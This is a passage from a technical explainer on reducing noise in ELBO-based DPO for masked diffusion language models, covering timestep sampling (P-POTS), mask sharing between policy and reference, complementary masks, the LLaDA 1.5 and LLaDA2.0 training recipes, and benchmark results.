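To reduce the noise in each pair's score in DPO, the strata would have to divide the $n$ timesteps within each ELBO estimate. Spreading timesteps across a batch would leave each score as noisy as before, so it wouldn't correct the loss bias or the pair weights. Stratifying within each estimate would need no additional forward passes, and it would apply to both the policy and the reference. Neither *LLaDA 1.5* nor Jia and colleagues tested it.

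### P-POTS: drawing some timesteps more often

The main timestep method from Jia and colleagues, called P-POTS, draws timesteps from a non-uniform density $p(t)$ and divides each result by $p(t)$. A timestep that comes up twice as often counts half as much each time, so the estimate is unbiased for any density that is positive everywhere. The variance of one such estimate is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{g(t)^2 + v(t)}{p(t)} \, dt - B^2$$

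and it is smallest when $p(t)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{g(t)^2 + v(t)}$, the typical size of a result at that timestep. In the example with $g(t) = -10 - 90t^2$ and no mask noise, the best density is $(10 + 90t^2)/40$. At $t = 0.2$ the result is −13.6 and the density 0.34, and at $t = 1$ they are −100 and 2.5. Both ratios are −40, as they are at every other timestep, so each estimate is exactly right.

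For a real model, P-POTS has to estimate the two curves. Before training, it takes 15 examples and masks each one 15 times at each of 70 timesteps, for a total of 15,750 masked copies. It then fits a smooth function with seven parameters to the results. The optimal density also depends on differences between examples at the same timestep, but the fitting procedure measures only the variance within each example, so the density it produces is only approximately optimal. This causes no bias.

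Jia and colleagues compared P-POTS against uniform timesteps in supervised fine-tuning of LLaDA 8B Instruct. The table gives averages over three seeds. OpenScience is a set of questions from many academic fields.

| Dataset | Loss variance, uniform → P-POTS | Accuracy, uniform → P-POTS |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.257 → 0.172 | 52.5 → 58.6 |
| OpenScience | 2.09 → 1.65 | 45.5 → 46.8 |
| HiTab | 1.01 → 0.75 | 58.7 → 61.4 |

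The variance fell by 21% to 33%, even though the measure includes differences between examples, which no choice of timesteps can remove. Accuracy improved most clearly on GSM8K, where the worst P-POTS run beat the best uniform run. On the other two datasets, the ranges overlap. Combining P-POTS with complementary masks gave larger gains.

Jia and colleagues suggest extending P-POTS to reinforcement learning but did not test it there or with DPO. In DPO with shared masks, the relevant curve is the difference between the policy's ELBO and the reference's, rather than the ELBO of one model. This difference is zero at every timestep when training begins, so there is nothing to fit at first. It grows as the policy changes, so P-POTS would have to estimate the density during training and update it. Jia and colleagues fit the density only once, and they note that it can become outdated even in supervised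 fine-tuning.

Jia and colleagues minimized the variance of the loss because it is a single number, whereas a gradient has billions of components that may each have a different optimal density. But a density chosen this way could make the gradient noisier. The density in the example above rarely draws light masks and gives them a large weight, and *LLaDA 1.5* measured the most gradient noise with light masks. Based on those measurements, taken at four fixed timesteps, this density would raise the average gradient variance due to masks from 10.6 to 19.2. A fitted density would probably be less extreme, since mask noise at small $t$ would increase the density there.

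## Using the same masks for policy and reference

Using the same masks for the policy and the reference gives their ELBO estimates nearly the same error, most of which cancels when DPO subtracts one estimate from the other. Each estimate remains as noisy as before, whereas a larger sampling budget or better timesteps would make it less noisy. Sharing masks adds no forward passes, because both models need one on some masked copy anyway. In the measurements from *LLaDA 1.5*, it reduced the score variance about a thousandfold, far more than any change to the budget or its allocation, but it reduced the gradient variance much less.

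### How the errors cancel

With mask sharing, the training code builds each masked copy of the chosen response once and runs both models on it. It then does the same for the rejected response, with fresh masks. When a copy has $l$ masked tokens, the two results differ by

$$\frac{L}{l} \sum_{i \text{ masked}} \log \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_l)}$$

Anything that makes the masked tokens equally hard for both models cancels in this ratio. In the earlier hypothetical 100-token response, the random choice of $l$ alone gave a one-copy ELBO estimate a standard deviation of about 17. Suppose training has raised every token's log-probability by 0.02, whatever the masks, so the policy's ELBO gain over the reference is 2. Every estimate of the gain is exactly 2 when the models share masks, whereas separate masks give estimates that average 2 but have a standard deviation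 of about 24.

More generally, let $V_B$ be the variance of one ELBO estimate, assumed equal for both models, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two models' estimates for one fixed response. Then

$$\text{Var}\big[\hat{B}_\theta - \hat{B}_{\text{ref}}\big] = V_B + V_B - 2\rho V_B = 2V_B(1 - \rho)$$

If the policy and reference use separate masks, $\rho$ is zero and the difference between their ELBO estimates has variance $2V_B$. The chosen and rejected responses have independent masks, so the score variance is $\beta^2$ times the sum of the variances of their policy-reference differences. If $\rho$ is the same for both responses, sharing masks between the policy and reference multiplies the score variance by $1 - \rho$.

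Proposition 2 in *LLaDA 1.5* states that sharing masks between the policy and the reference lowers the score variance whenever their ELBO estimates are positively correlated. The paper describes this condition as natural because the policy starts as a copy of the reference. Even two independently trained models would probably meet it, since both would predict masked tokens more accurately when less of the response is masked. The proposition doesn't give the size of the reduction.

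At the start of training the policy and reference are identical, so shared masks give every pair a score of exactly 0, a weight of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. The first batch therefore tests the code. If its loss differs from 0.693 by more than rounding error, the two models did not receive the same inputs or did not process them in the same way. With separate masks, the first estimated scores consist entirely of noise.

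With shared masks, the noise grows as the policy moves away from the reference, but so does the true score. For small changes, moving twice as far in the same direction doubles both the true score and the standard deviation of its estimate, so the relative error stays about the same. With separate masks, the noise is already at its full level at the first step, when the true scores are still close to zero.

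### When the two models' estimates vary by different amounts

The response "she sells" shows a second source of leftover noise. Take the reference probabilities used earlier and suppose that training raises all four slightly. With both words masked, "she" goes from 0.5 to 0.55 and "sells" from 0.1 to 0.12. With the other word visible, "sells" goes from 0.4 to 0.44 and "she" from 0.9 to 0.91. Form B then gives these results:

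| Words masked | Chance | Reference | Policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | −3.00 | −2.72 | 0.28 |
| Only "sells" | 1/4 | −1.83 | −1.64 | 0.19 |
| Only "she" | 1/4 | −0.21 | −0.19 | 0.02 |

The true gain is 0.19. A one-copy estimate has a standard deviation of 1.54 with separate masks and 0.10 with shared masks, so sharing masks reduces the variance from 2.38 to 0.011.

The correlation between the two models' results is 0.99997, which would imply a variance below 0.0001 if the equal-variance formula applied. The actual figure is over a hundred times higher because the policy's results vary less than the reference's, with standard deviations of 1.04 and 1.14. Writing $\sigma_\theta$ and $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ for these, the exact formula is

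$$\text{Var}\big[\hat{B}_\theta - \hat{B}_{\text{ref}}\big] = (\sigma_\theta - \sigma_{\text{ref}})^2 + 2\,\sigma_\theta\,\sigma_{\text{ref}}\,(1 - \rho)$$

Even a perfect correlation leaves some noise if training has made one model's estimates more variable than the other's.

### The measured reduction

With four masked copies per estimate, *LLaDA 1.5* measured a score variance of 2.2 when the policy and reference shared masks and 2,183.7 when they didn't. Sharing also reduced the variance of the loss from 62.0 to 0.0031. If the two models' estimates have equal variance, the ratio of the score variances is $1 - \rho = 0.001$, so their correlation $\rho$ is about 0.999. If the variances differ, the correlation must be higher. A standard deviation 4.4% lower for the policy's estimates than for the reference's would be enough to account for the entire 2.2.

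With $\beta = 0.2$, these variances give the estimated ELBO gain on a single response a standard deviation of about 5 with shared masks and 165 with separate ones. Reaching the same standard deviation with separate masks would take roughly 4,000 masked copies per estimate instead of four.

A rough estimate of the reference's ELBO from the same masks is far more useful here than an exact one, because its error matches the policy's. The reference never changes, so its ELBO could be computed very accurately once and stored, but this would leave all of the policy's noise, and the score variance would fall only by half, to about 1,090.

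The ratio of about 1,000 applies to one checkpoint from VRPO training. It should be larger earlier in training, when the policy is closer to the reference, and smaller if a higher learning rate or a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from it.

### Correlations during training

*LLaDA 1.5* also checked the positive-correlation assumption directly at several points in training. For 128 random examples, the policy and the reference each estimated the ELBO from the same four masked copies. The correlation between the two sets of 128 estimates was as follows:

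| Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 | Step 100 | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999985 | 0.999962 | 0.999927 | 0.999890 | 0.999848 | 0.999152 |

These correlations are across different examples, whereas Proposition 2 concerns repeated maskings of one fixed response. Responses differ greatly in length and difficulty. Both models give a long response a much lower ELBO than a short one regardless of the mask, which raises the correlation across examples.

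Suppose the two models' true ELBOs are perfectly correlated across the 128 responses and have a standard deviation of 400, and masking adds noise with a standard deviation of 117, the level implied by the score variance without sharing. Separate masks would produce a correlation of about 0.92 between the two models' estimates across examples, although the correlation for any fixed response would be zero. With shared masks, the final value of 0.999152 could reflect a fixed-response correlation of only 0.989. Sharing would then reduce the variance about 90-fold instead of a thousandfold.

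In the other direction, training raises some ELBOs and lowers others, which reduces the correlation across examples without adding masking noise. The published values are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the correlation that the proposition needs. The variance ratio is better evidence because it comes from repeated calculations on the same pairs.

The gap between the correlation and 1 grew tenfold between steps 20 and 100, and by the end of training it was 57 times its size at step 20. This is consistent with a policy that gradually moves away from the reference but stays close enough for most of the noise to cancel.

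### Why the gradient benefits less

Sharing masks makes the weight on each preference pair less noisy, but not the direction of the update, because the reference model contributes no gradient. The gradient variance therefore fell only from 10.6 to 2.5.

A pair's weight always lies between 0 and 1, but with separate masks it is close to one or the other almost at random. If the true score is 0, the average square of the weight is about 0.5 instead of 0.25, which doubles the contribution of the direction noise. This effect is greater on pairs that the policy has already learned, where the square should be only 0.0025. The random weight also adds some variance by multiplying the average gradient by nearly 0 or nearly 1.

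With shared masks, a single masked copy had a score variance of 44.0, about one-fiftieth of the variance for four copies without sharing. But its gradient variance was higher, at 13.0 compared with 10.6, so sharing can't replace a larger budget. Gradient variance alone still understates the value of sharing, because it doesn't include the bias from noisy weights.

Without shared masks, benchmark scores fell much less than one might expect from these variances. *LLaDA 1.5* hypothesizes that separate masks expose the model to more varied data. However, the policy trains on the same number of masked copies with or without sharing, and the additional masks go to the reference, which doesn't learn from them.

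### Antithetic variates and common random numbers

*LLaDA 1.5* calls mask sharing antithetic sampling, after the classical method of antithetic variates. Statisticians normally use that name for a different technique. In his lecture slides, Haas (2020), in *Efficiency-Improvement Techniques*, distinguishes two methods:

- Antithetic variates improve the estimate of a single average by pairing each random draw with its opposite. The two errors should have opposite signs, so the method needs negative correlation. The lecture notes *Antithetic variables I* define the word "antithetic" in the same way.
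- Common random numbers compare two systems by running both on the same random draws. The errors should be alike, so the method needs positive correlation.

The fair die from the first section illustrates both techniques. To estimate its average with antithetic variates, we pair each roll $x$ with $7 - x$, and the mean of each pair is always 3.5. Now suppose we want to estimate how much the average drops if every six is misread as a five. The true drop is 1/6. If we use one roll for the correct reading and another for the misreading, the difference has a variance of 5.1. Reading the same roll both ways gives a difference of 0 or 1, with a variance of only 0.14.

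Mask sharing is an instance of common random numbers, with the policy and the reference as the two systems. Calling it "antithetic" makes some sense if one treats the difference as a sum, because the policy's estimate and the reference's estimate with its sign reversed are negatively correlated. This may be the negative correlation to which *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* attributes the benefit of mask sharing. But taking "antithetic" literally and giving the reference the opposite masks would increase the variance to between $2V_B$ and $4V_B$.

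### Complementary masks

*DiffuCoder* (2025) introduced a true antithetic method for masked diffusion, called coupled sampling, for reinforcement learning on code. It draws timesteps in pairs, $t$ and $1 - t$, and gives the two copies of the sequence complementary masks, so every token is hidden in one copy and visible in the other. According to the code repository *ml diffucoder*, the motivation is that the loss uses log-probabilities only at masked positions, which is inefficient and noisy when there are few copies.

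Coupling helps because one copy is heavily masked when the other is lightly masked. In the hypothetical 100-token response, a copy with 20 masked tokens gives an average result of −22, and its complement, with 80, gives −58. Their mean is the ELBO, −40. When the average result falls in a straight line as masking increases, as it does here, every pair has this same mean, so coupling removes almost all the noise from the masking level. Coupling removes less of this noise when the average result follows a curve. For the earlier example with $g(t) = -10 - 90t^2$, two independent copies leave a standard deviation of 19 and a coupled pair leaves 6.7.

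*DiffuCoder* proves that coupling reduces variance and reports a 4.4% higher score on the coding benchmark EvalPlus after reinforcement learning on 21,000 examples. That gain comes from the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much coupling contributed.

ESPO, the reinforcement learning method in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, combines coupling with mask sharing. It shares masks wherever it subtracts one ELBO from another, including between the current policy and an earlier version. It also adapts coupling to Form B. Since the complement of a fully masked copy has no masks, ESPO draws $l$ from 0 to $L$, replaces the factor $L/l$ with $(L+1)/l$, and counts an unmasked copy as 0. The estimate still equals the ELBO on average.

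The two techniques reduce different parts of the noise, so their benefits can add up. For the gain of 0.19 on "she sells", with two masked copies per ELBO estimate, the variances are:

| | Independent copies | Complementary copies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate masks for policy and reference | 1.19 | 0.21 |
| Shared masks for policy and reference | 0.0054 | 0.0005 |

Haas warns that combining the two methods can increase the variance. With shared masks, the noise comes from how the policy's gain varies between maskings, so coupling helps only if maskings with unusually large gains tend to have complements with unusually small ones. Suppose instead that the gain is largest when half the tokens are masked and falls off equally on both sides. The two copies in a pair would then have about the same gain, and the variance would be about twice that of two independent copies.

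For DPO, the most promising use of complementary masks is to reduce the noise in the direction of the update, which mask sharing can't change. Earlier measurements suggested that most of this noise comes from which tokens are masked, and a complementary pair masks every token once. But the pair doesn't weight all tokens equally. If one copy masks 10 tokens out of 100 and the other masks the remaining 90, each of the 10 counts nine times as much as each of the 90.

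Adding a complement to every copy would nearly double DPO's compute, whereas with ESPO's settings it raises the total by only about 16%. Using four complementary pairs in place of eight independent copies would require no extra compute. *LLaDA 1.5* suggests that coupled sampling could be combined with VRPO but does not test the combination.

### Sharing timesteps between the two responses

The chosen and rejected responses contain different tokens, so they can't share masks, but they could share timesteps. VRPO draws timesteps separately for each response, while Diffusion-DPO and D2-DPO use the same timestep for both.

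Sharing timesteps between the two responses reduces the score variance only if the policy's gains on them rise and fall together as the timestep changes. Successful preference training could easily make the gains move in opposite directions. Suppose the gain is $4t$ on the chosen response and $-2t$ on the rejected one, for averages of +2 and −1. With a shared timestep, the difference is $6t$, which has a variance of 3.0, compared with 1.7 for separate timesteps.

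DPO can also lower both ELBOs, as long as the rejected one falls further. If the gains are $-2t$ and $-8t$, the average difference is again 3, but sharing the timestep now reduces the variance from 5.7 to 3.0. Whether sharing is better could therefore vary between pairs and change during training. *LLaDA 1.5* measured variances with the same timestep for both responses, but it held that timestep fixed, so the results don't show whether sharing is better when timesteps are random.

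Using the same timestep for both responses might improve the direction of the update more consistently. Both responses contribute gradients through the policy, while the reference model contributes none. If the two responses' gradients are similar at similar masking levels, subtracting one from the other at the same timestep would cancel some of the noise that remains after the policy and reference share masks.

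## Running the training: the LLaDA 1.5 recipe and its use at larger scale

VRPO combines the choices from the previous sections in one training loop. *LLaDA 1.5* used this loop to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 350,000 preference pairs. *LLaDA2.0* later applied ELBO-based DPO to models with up to 100 billion parameters. It used one masked copy per estimate and adapted the ELBO to text generated in blocks.

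### One update, step by step

1. Take a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses.
2. For the chosen response, of length $L$, draw eight counts from 1 to $L$. For each count $l$, make a copy with $l$ randomly chosen response tokens masked. Leave the prompt intact.
3. Run the policy and the frozen reference on the same eight copies.
4. For each model and copy, add up the log-probabilities of the true tokens behind the masks and multiply by $L/l$. Average the eight results to get $\hat{B}_\theta(y_w)$ and $\hat{B}_{\text{ref}}(y_w)$.
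5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the rejected response, with new counts and masks.
6. Compute the score $\hat{s} = \beta[\hat{B}_\theta(y_w) - \hat{B}_{\text{ref}}(y_w)] - \beta[\hat{B}_\theta(y_l) - \hat{B}_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]$ and the loss $-\log \sigma(\hat{s})$.
7. Add a supervised fine-tuning loss, multiplied by 0.05.
8. Average the total over the 64 pairs in the batch, compute its gradient and update the policy.

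Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and one copy masks 50 of them. If the log-probabilities of the masked tokens sum to −30 under the policy and −31 under the reference, multiplying by 200/50 = 4 gives −120 and −124, so the policy's gain estimated from this copy is 4. If the eight gains average 3.2 on the chosen response and −1.8 on the rejected one, the score is 0.2 × (3.2 + 1.8) = 1.0. The preference loss is then 0.31, and the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.27.

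### Computation and memory

Each pair requires 32 forward passes, because there are four ELBOs with eight copies each. The policy's 16 forward passes are each followed by a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. A pair therefore requires about as much computation as 64 forward passes, a quarter of it for the reference.

*LLaDA 1.5* reports a total of about 405 GPU-hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-center GPUs. That is roughly 4.2 GPU-seconds per pair, or two days on a machine with eight GPUs. According to the paper, this is less than 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining. With one copy per estimate, the same run would take about 50 GPU-hours.

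Memory can be a tighter limit than time. The weight $\sigma(-\hat{s})$ depends on all the copies for a pair, so the simplest implementation keeps the intermediate results of all 16 policy passes until it has computed the score. A slower alternative adds 16 forward passes per pair to compute the score without gradients, then processes the copies one at a time with the resulting weight. Applying the log-sigmoid to each copy separately would also save memory, but it would change the loss to Diffusion-DPO's.

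The reference model doesn't have to be in memory during training. Since the recipe uses each pair only once, a program could draw all the masks in advance, run the reference model on them, and store its ELBO estimates with the random seeds. The training run would then recreate the same masks for the policy from those seeds. This would avoid holding a second 8-billion-parameter model in memory, without changing the amount of computation.

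### The preference pairs

The 350,000 pairs are internal data. The team removed samples with personal information or offensive content, then near-duplicates. It used reward models to rank the remaining samples and select good ones, and replaced some of the chosen responses with outputs from stronger language models. *LLaDA 1.5* doesn't name those models or give the share of responses replaced.

| Topic | Share of pairs |
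|---|---|
| Creative writing | 35% |
| Knowledge questions | 18% |
| Language-processing tasks | 16% |
| Mathematics | 14% |
| Recommendation | 7% |
| Code generation | 5% |
| Reasoning | 3% |
| Safety and other | about 2% |

According to the paper, this mix shows that VRPO needs only a small amount of data from any one domain. But the mathematics share, 14% of 350,000 pairs, is still 49,000 pairs, nearly five times as many as in Math Step DPO 10K, the public dataset the paper uses for a separate test.

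Two published examples show what the preference pairs look like. In one, the prompt asks for one of three statements in capital letters. The chosen response follows the instruction, while the rejected one copies the statement in ordinary letters. The other is a multiple-choice question about the water cycle. The chosen response gives the right option with a two-sentence explanation, and the rejected response is just the letter of a wrong option. If that letter is the rejected response's only token, the ELBO estimate for that response has no masking noise, so all the noise in the score comes from the chosen response.

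Filtering and ranking protect against training on bad examples. Replacing chosen responses can widen the quality gap within a pair, but it also introduces differences unrelated to quality. If the stronger models write longer answers or format them differently, the policy can raise its score by imitating their length or formatting.

### Settings and what they guard against

*LLaDA 1.5* trained with $\beta = 0.2$ for one pass through the data, which took about 5,470 updates at 64 pairs per batch. The learning rate rose to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ over the first 15 updates, then fell along a cosine curve.

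**Learning rate and epochs.** The low learning rate and single epoch limit how far the policy can move from the reference and how closely it can fit individual pairs. The optimizer, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a parameter typically moves by no more than about the learning rate per step. A parameter that moved in the same direction throughout training would change by only about 0.0014. The warm-up keeps the first steps small while AdamW's running averages are still unreliable. The weight decay of 0.01, which pulls parameters towards zero, shrinks them by only about 0.001% over the whole run because the learning rate is so low.

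**The value of β.** A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. With shared masks, a smaller $\beta$ does little to reduce noise. The score variance is proportional to $\beta^2$, but if $\beta$ is halved, the policy has to move about twice as far to reach the same score, and the extra distance adds enough noise to roughly cancel the reduction.

The paper adds a fine-tuning loss on the chosen response for stability. This loss helps prevent DPO from lowering the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses. It needs no extra forward passes if it reuses the policy's ELBO estimate for the chosen response.

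The paper doesn't say whether the fine-tuning loss is a sum or an average over tokens, which determines how strong the term is. At the start of training, the preference loss gives the gradient of the chosen response's ELBO a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A summed fine-tuning loss would add 0.05. Once the score reaches 3, the preference weight is below 0.01, so with a summed loss, training on that pair would mostly teach the model to imitate the chosen response. With an average over 500 tokens, the added weight would be 0.0001. If the published loss curves include this term, the loss is more likely an average, because a summed loss on a long response would add several points or more to curves that stay between 0.4 and 1.0.

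**Packing.** Each training sequence holds 4,096 tokens, the context length used in pretraining. A prompt and response totaling 400 tokens would leave 90% of the sequence empty, so the implementation packs several samples into each one. An attention mask, which controls which tokens the network can use for each prediction, keeps the samples separate. This is essential if two masked copies of the same response share a sequence, because the network could otherwise read tokens masked in one copy from the other.

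The recipe pads sequences with end-of-text tokens and excludes this padding from the loss. *LLaDA 1.5* reports that padding during supervised fine-tuning had already caused LLaDA 8B Instruct to generate too many of these tokens, which often cut its answers short. Counting them in preference training could have made this worse.

The team's ablations changed one part of the method at a time and covered only the number of copies, their division between timesteps and masks, and mask sharing. The team did not search over hyperparameters because it lacked the hardware, so the published settings worked but may not be close to the best. A noisier method such as naive DPO might also need a different learning rate or a larger batch.

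### An ELBO for text generated in blocks

LLaDA2.0 comes in two sizes, with 16 and 100 billion parameters. Bie and colleagues converted autoregressive models rather than training from scratch. They gradually increased the block size from 1 token to 4,096, then reduced it to a small size such as 32.

In block diffusion, the model generates blocks from left to right and uses masked diffusion within each one. A block size of 1 gives an autoregressive model, and a single block for the whole text gives ordinary masked diffusion. The log-probability of a response with $K$ blocks is a sum, as in an autoregressive model, but with one term per block:

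$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $y_k$ is block $k$ and $y_{<k}$ stands for all the blocks before it. Each term has its own ELBO, and adding them gives a lower bound for the whole response. With each token masked with probability $t$, the bound is

$$B_{\text{block}}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\text{masks}} \left[ \frac{1}{t} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \; \sum_{i \text{ masked in block } k} \log p_\theta\big(y_{k,i} \mid x, \, y_{<k}, \, y_{t,k}\big) \right]$$

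where $y_{t,k}$ is the masked version of block $k$. Bie and colleagues write the factor $1/t$ in a more general form, $\alpha_t'/(1-\alpha_t)$, where $\alpha_t$ is the chance that a token stays visible. Since $\alpha_t$ falls as $t$ rises, the factor as printed is negative and would make DPO favor the rejected response. Their text gives the correct version, with a minus sign in front.

If the response "she sells sea shells" is split into two blocks of two words, with "sells" and "sea" masked, ordinary masked diffusion predicts "sea" from "she" and "shells". Block diffusion predicts it from "she", "sells" and "shells", because the first block is complete by the time the model reaches the second. It predicts "sells" from "she" alone, because it can't use later blocks.

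The four words can come in 24 orders under ordinary masked diffusion but only four with two blocks. With fewer orders that can give different probabilities, the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability should usually be smaller, and it disappears at a block size of 1. The masking level should also cause less noise. Even when every token in the current block is masked, the model can use all the earlier blocks, so its predictions vary less between light and heavy masking. Preference training also matches actual use more closely, because LLaDA2.0 generates its answers block by block.

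The formula's estimates could be made less noisy. The formula uses one timestep for the whole response, so masking tends to be light or heavy in all the blocks at once. Drawing a separate timestep for each block would give the same average and, with 32 equally long blocks, reduce the variance from the masking level to about 1/32 of its current value. The factor $1/t$ also brings back the problem of Form A, where very small timesteps can produce extreme results. In supervised fine-tuning, Bie and colleagues limited the range of mask rates to avoid very light and very heavy masking, but they don't say whether they did the same for DPO. Masking an exact number of tokens in each block would be another solution.

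Evaluating a masked copy takes more computation than in LLaDA 1.5 because the network processes the masked response and the complete response together, which roughly doubles the number of response tokens per forward pass. Processing both lets the network evaluate all the blocks in one pass, using an attention mask that lets each masked block attend to itself and the complete versions of earlier blocks.

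### Preference training in LLaDA2.0

After supervised fine-tuning, Bie and colleagues trained with DPO on 1.5 million pairs covering general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and other areas. They used the fine-tuned model as the reference and started DPO at the learning rate where fine-tuning had ended, to avoid a sudden change.

| | LLaDA 1.5 | LLaDA2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 350,000 | 1.5 million |
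| Masked copies per ELBO estimate | 8 | 1 |
| Same masks for policy and reference | Yes | Not reported |
| $\beta$ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | Peak of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Value not reported |
| Batch size | 64 | Not reported |
| Weight of added fine-tuning loss | 0.05 | No such term in the published loss |
| Comparison with and without DPO | Yes | No |

One epoch takes 11.2 million forward passes with the LLaDA 1.5 recipe and 6 million with the LLaDA2.0 recipe. Each LLaDA2.0 pass processes about twice as many tokens for the same response, so the two recipes process a similar total number of tokens if their responses have similar lengths. The LLaDA2.0 recipe divides those tokens among more than four times as many pairs.

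Whether that is a good trade depends heavily on whether the policy and reference models share masks. With one masked copy and separate masks, noise dominated the scores in the *LLaDA 1.5* experiments. Block diffusion should reduce this noise, but nobody has published score variances for LLaDA2.0. Its training may well have shared masks, since the simplest code masks a batch once and passes it to both models, but the published formula is compatible with either choice.

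LLaDA2.0 shows that ELBO-based DPO can be part of the training of a competitive model with 100 billion parameters. It doesn't include a comparison that shows how much DPO contributed or whether one masked copy was enough. Bie and colleagues did run one for another part of their post-training, an extra loss that makes the model more confident in its correct predictions. They also list scores for an earlier preview of each model. The smaller model's average rose from 54.67 in the preview to 64.34, but they don't attribute this gain to DPO.

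### Later models

The next two releases in the series describe reinforcement learning instead of the DPO used in LLaDA2.0. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept the two model sizes and added the ability to correct tokens the model has already written. Its post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and the paper doesn't mention a DPO stage or give a reason for leaving it out.

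Parts of the VRPO method remain, however. The reinforcement learning update needs the ratio $\rho$ between a response's probabilities under the current policy and an earlier version of it, and LLaDA2.1 estimates this ratio from block ELBOs:

$$\log \rho(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ \log p_\theta(y_k \mid z_n, x) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y_k \mid z_n, x) \big]$$

Each input $z_n$ combines a masked copy of the response at timestep $t_n$ with the complete response. Both versions of the policy receive the same inputs, a practice called mask sharing. The timesteps, with their weights $w_n$, resemble the quadrature in GDPO. The report doesn't give the number of timesteps $N$, but Tang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with ELBO estimates can work with as few as four masked copies.

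The separate effect of this stage is unknown, as with DPO in LLaDA2.0. The larger model's average score rose from 72.43 to 73.54 in its slower, more accurate mode, but LLaDA2.1 introduced token editing and reinforcement learning at the same time.

The model card for inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash* describes a 100-billion-parameter model for tool use over many turns. Ant Group publishes the series under the name inclusionAI. The model can insert and delete tokens, and its training extends LLaDA2.1's reinforcement learning method to these operations. The card doesn't mention DPO either. *Diff Diffusion* (2026), a paper on code editing, dates the model's technical report to July 2026.

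Researchers still use ELBO-based DPO. *AR-MAP* (2026), which studies whether autoregressive models can act as teachers for diffusion models, describes the same substitution of ELBOs for log-probabilities. Its printed loss contains $\log(B_\theta / B_{\text{ref}})$, although the method described in the text requires a difference between ELBOs. Implementations should use the difference. With ELBOs of −40 for the policy and −42 for the reference, the difference is +2, a gain for the policy, while the logarithm of the ratio is −0.05, which has the wrong sign.

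## What the benchmark gains show

LLaDA 1.5 scored higher than the fine-tuned LLaDA it was trained from on all nine benchmarks reported in *LLaDA 1.5*. Other groups confirmed that it follows instructions better, but they found little of the reported gain in school mathematics. Variance reduction explains part of the improvement. The larger sampling budget appears to have helped more than mask sharing, although sharing removes far more noise from the preference scores.

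### Nine benchmarks and three models

Three of the benchmarks cover mathematics and science. GSM8K has 1,319 school word problems and Math has 5,000 competition problems, and both are scored by comparing the model's final answer with a known one. GPQA has multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, and the published scores are consistent with its 198-question "diamond" version. For two more, HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes short programs that are run against tests.

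*LLaDA 1.5* groups the other four as "alignment tasks". None of them tests safety, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. They measure how well it follows instructions and how highly a judge rates its answers:

- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a reply entirely in capital letters.
- Arena-Hard has 500 demanding user prompts. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins.
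- MT-Bench (80 two-turn conversations) and AlignBench (683 questions in Chinese) have a judge model grade each answer from 1 to 10.

The judge for the last three was gpt-4-32k, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned LLaDA | Naive DPO | LLaDA 1.5 | Gain of LLaDA 1.5 over fine-tuned LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 80.7 | 83.3 | about 62 of 1,319 problems |
| Math | 42.2 | 41.6 | 42.6 | about 20 of 5,000 problems |
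| GPQA | 33.3 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 7 of 198 questions |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 5 of 164 problems |
| MBPP | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 9 of 500 problems |
| IFEval | 62.2 | 62.0 | 66.2 | about 22 of 541 prompts |
| Arena-Hard | 10.0 | 11.9 | 14.3 | about 22 of 500 comparisons |
| AlignBench (out of 10) | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 0.5 per answer |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 per answer |

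Over the seven benchmarks scored in percent, the average is 45.2 for fine-tuned LLaDA, 45.7 for naive DPO and 48.4 for LLaDA 1.5. Naive DPO raised five of the nine scores and lowered four, so its overall effect was small.

Several of the gains are small when counted in problems solved or points scored. On HumanEval, LLaDA 1.5 solved five more problems. Even if the two models differed on only those five, the same model would win all five by chance one time in 16. The models probably differed on many more problems, which makes a net difference of five more likely to occur by chance. The gain on MT-Bench is 16 extra points across 160 answers.

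The GSM8K result is much stronger. The gain of 4.7 points on 1,319 problems is about three standard errors, even if we treat the two scores as coming from separate sets of problems. Luck in the choice of problems therefore can't easily explain the gain, though differences in the test setup still could.

The abstract of the 2025 *LLaDA 1.5* preprint described the improvement as consistent and significant. The published abstract keeps "consistently" but drops "significantly".

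### Variation between training runs

Training involves random choices, including the masks, so training twice in the same way gives slightly different models. The team trained LLaDA 1.5 three times with different random seeds and tested each model on six benchmarks. It left out the three judged benchmarks because the judge adds its own variation.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5, main run | Mean of three runs | 95% interval for the mean |
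|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 81.4 to 84.3 |
| Math | 42.2 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 42.2 to 43.8 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 33.1 to 38.3 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 50.3 to 53.7 |
| MBPP | 41.0 | 42.8 | 42.3 | 40.4 to 44.1 |
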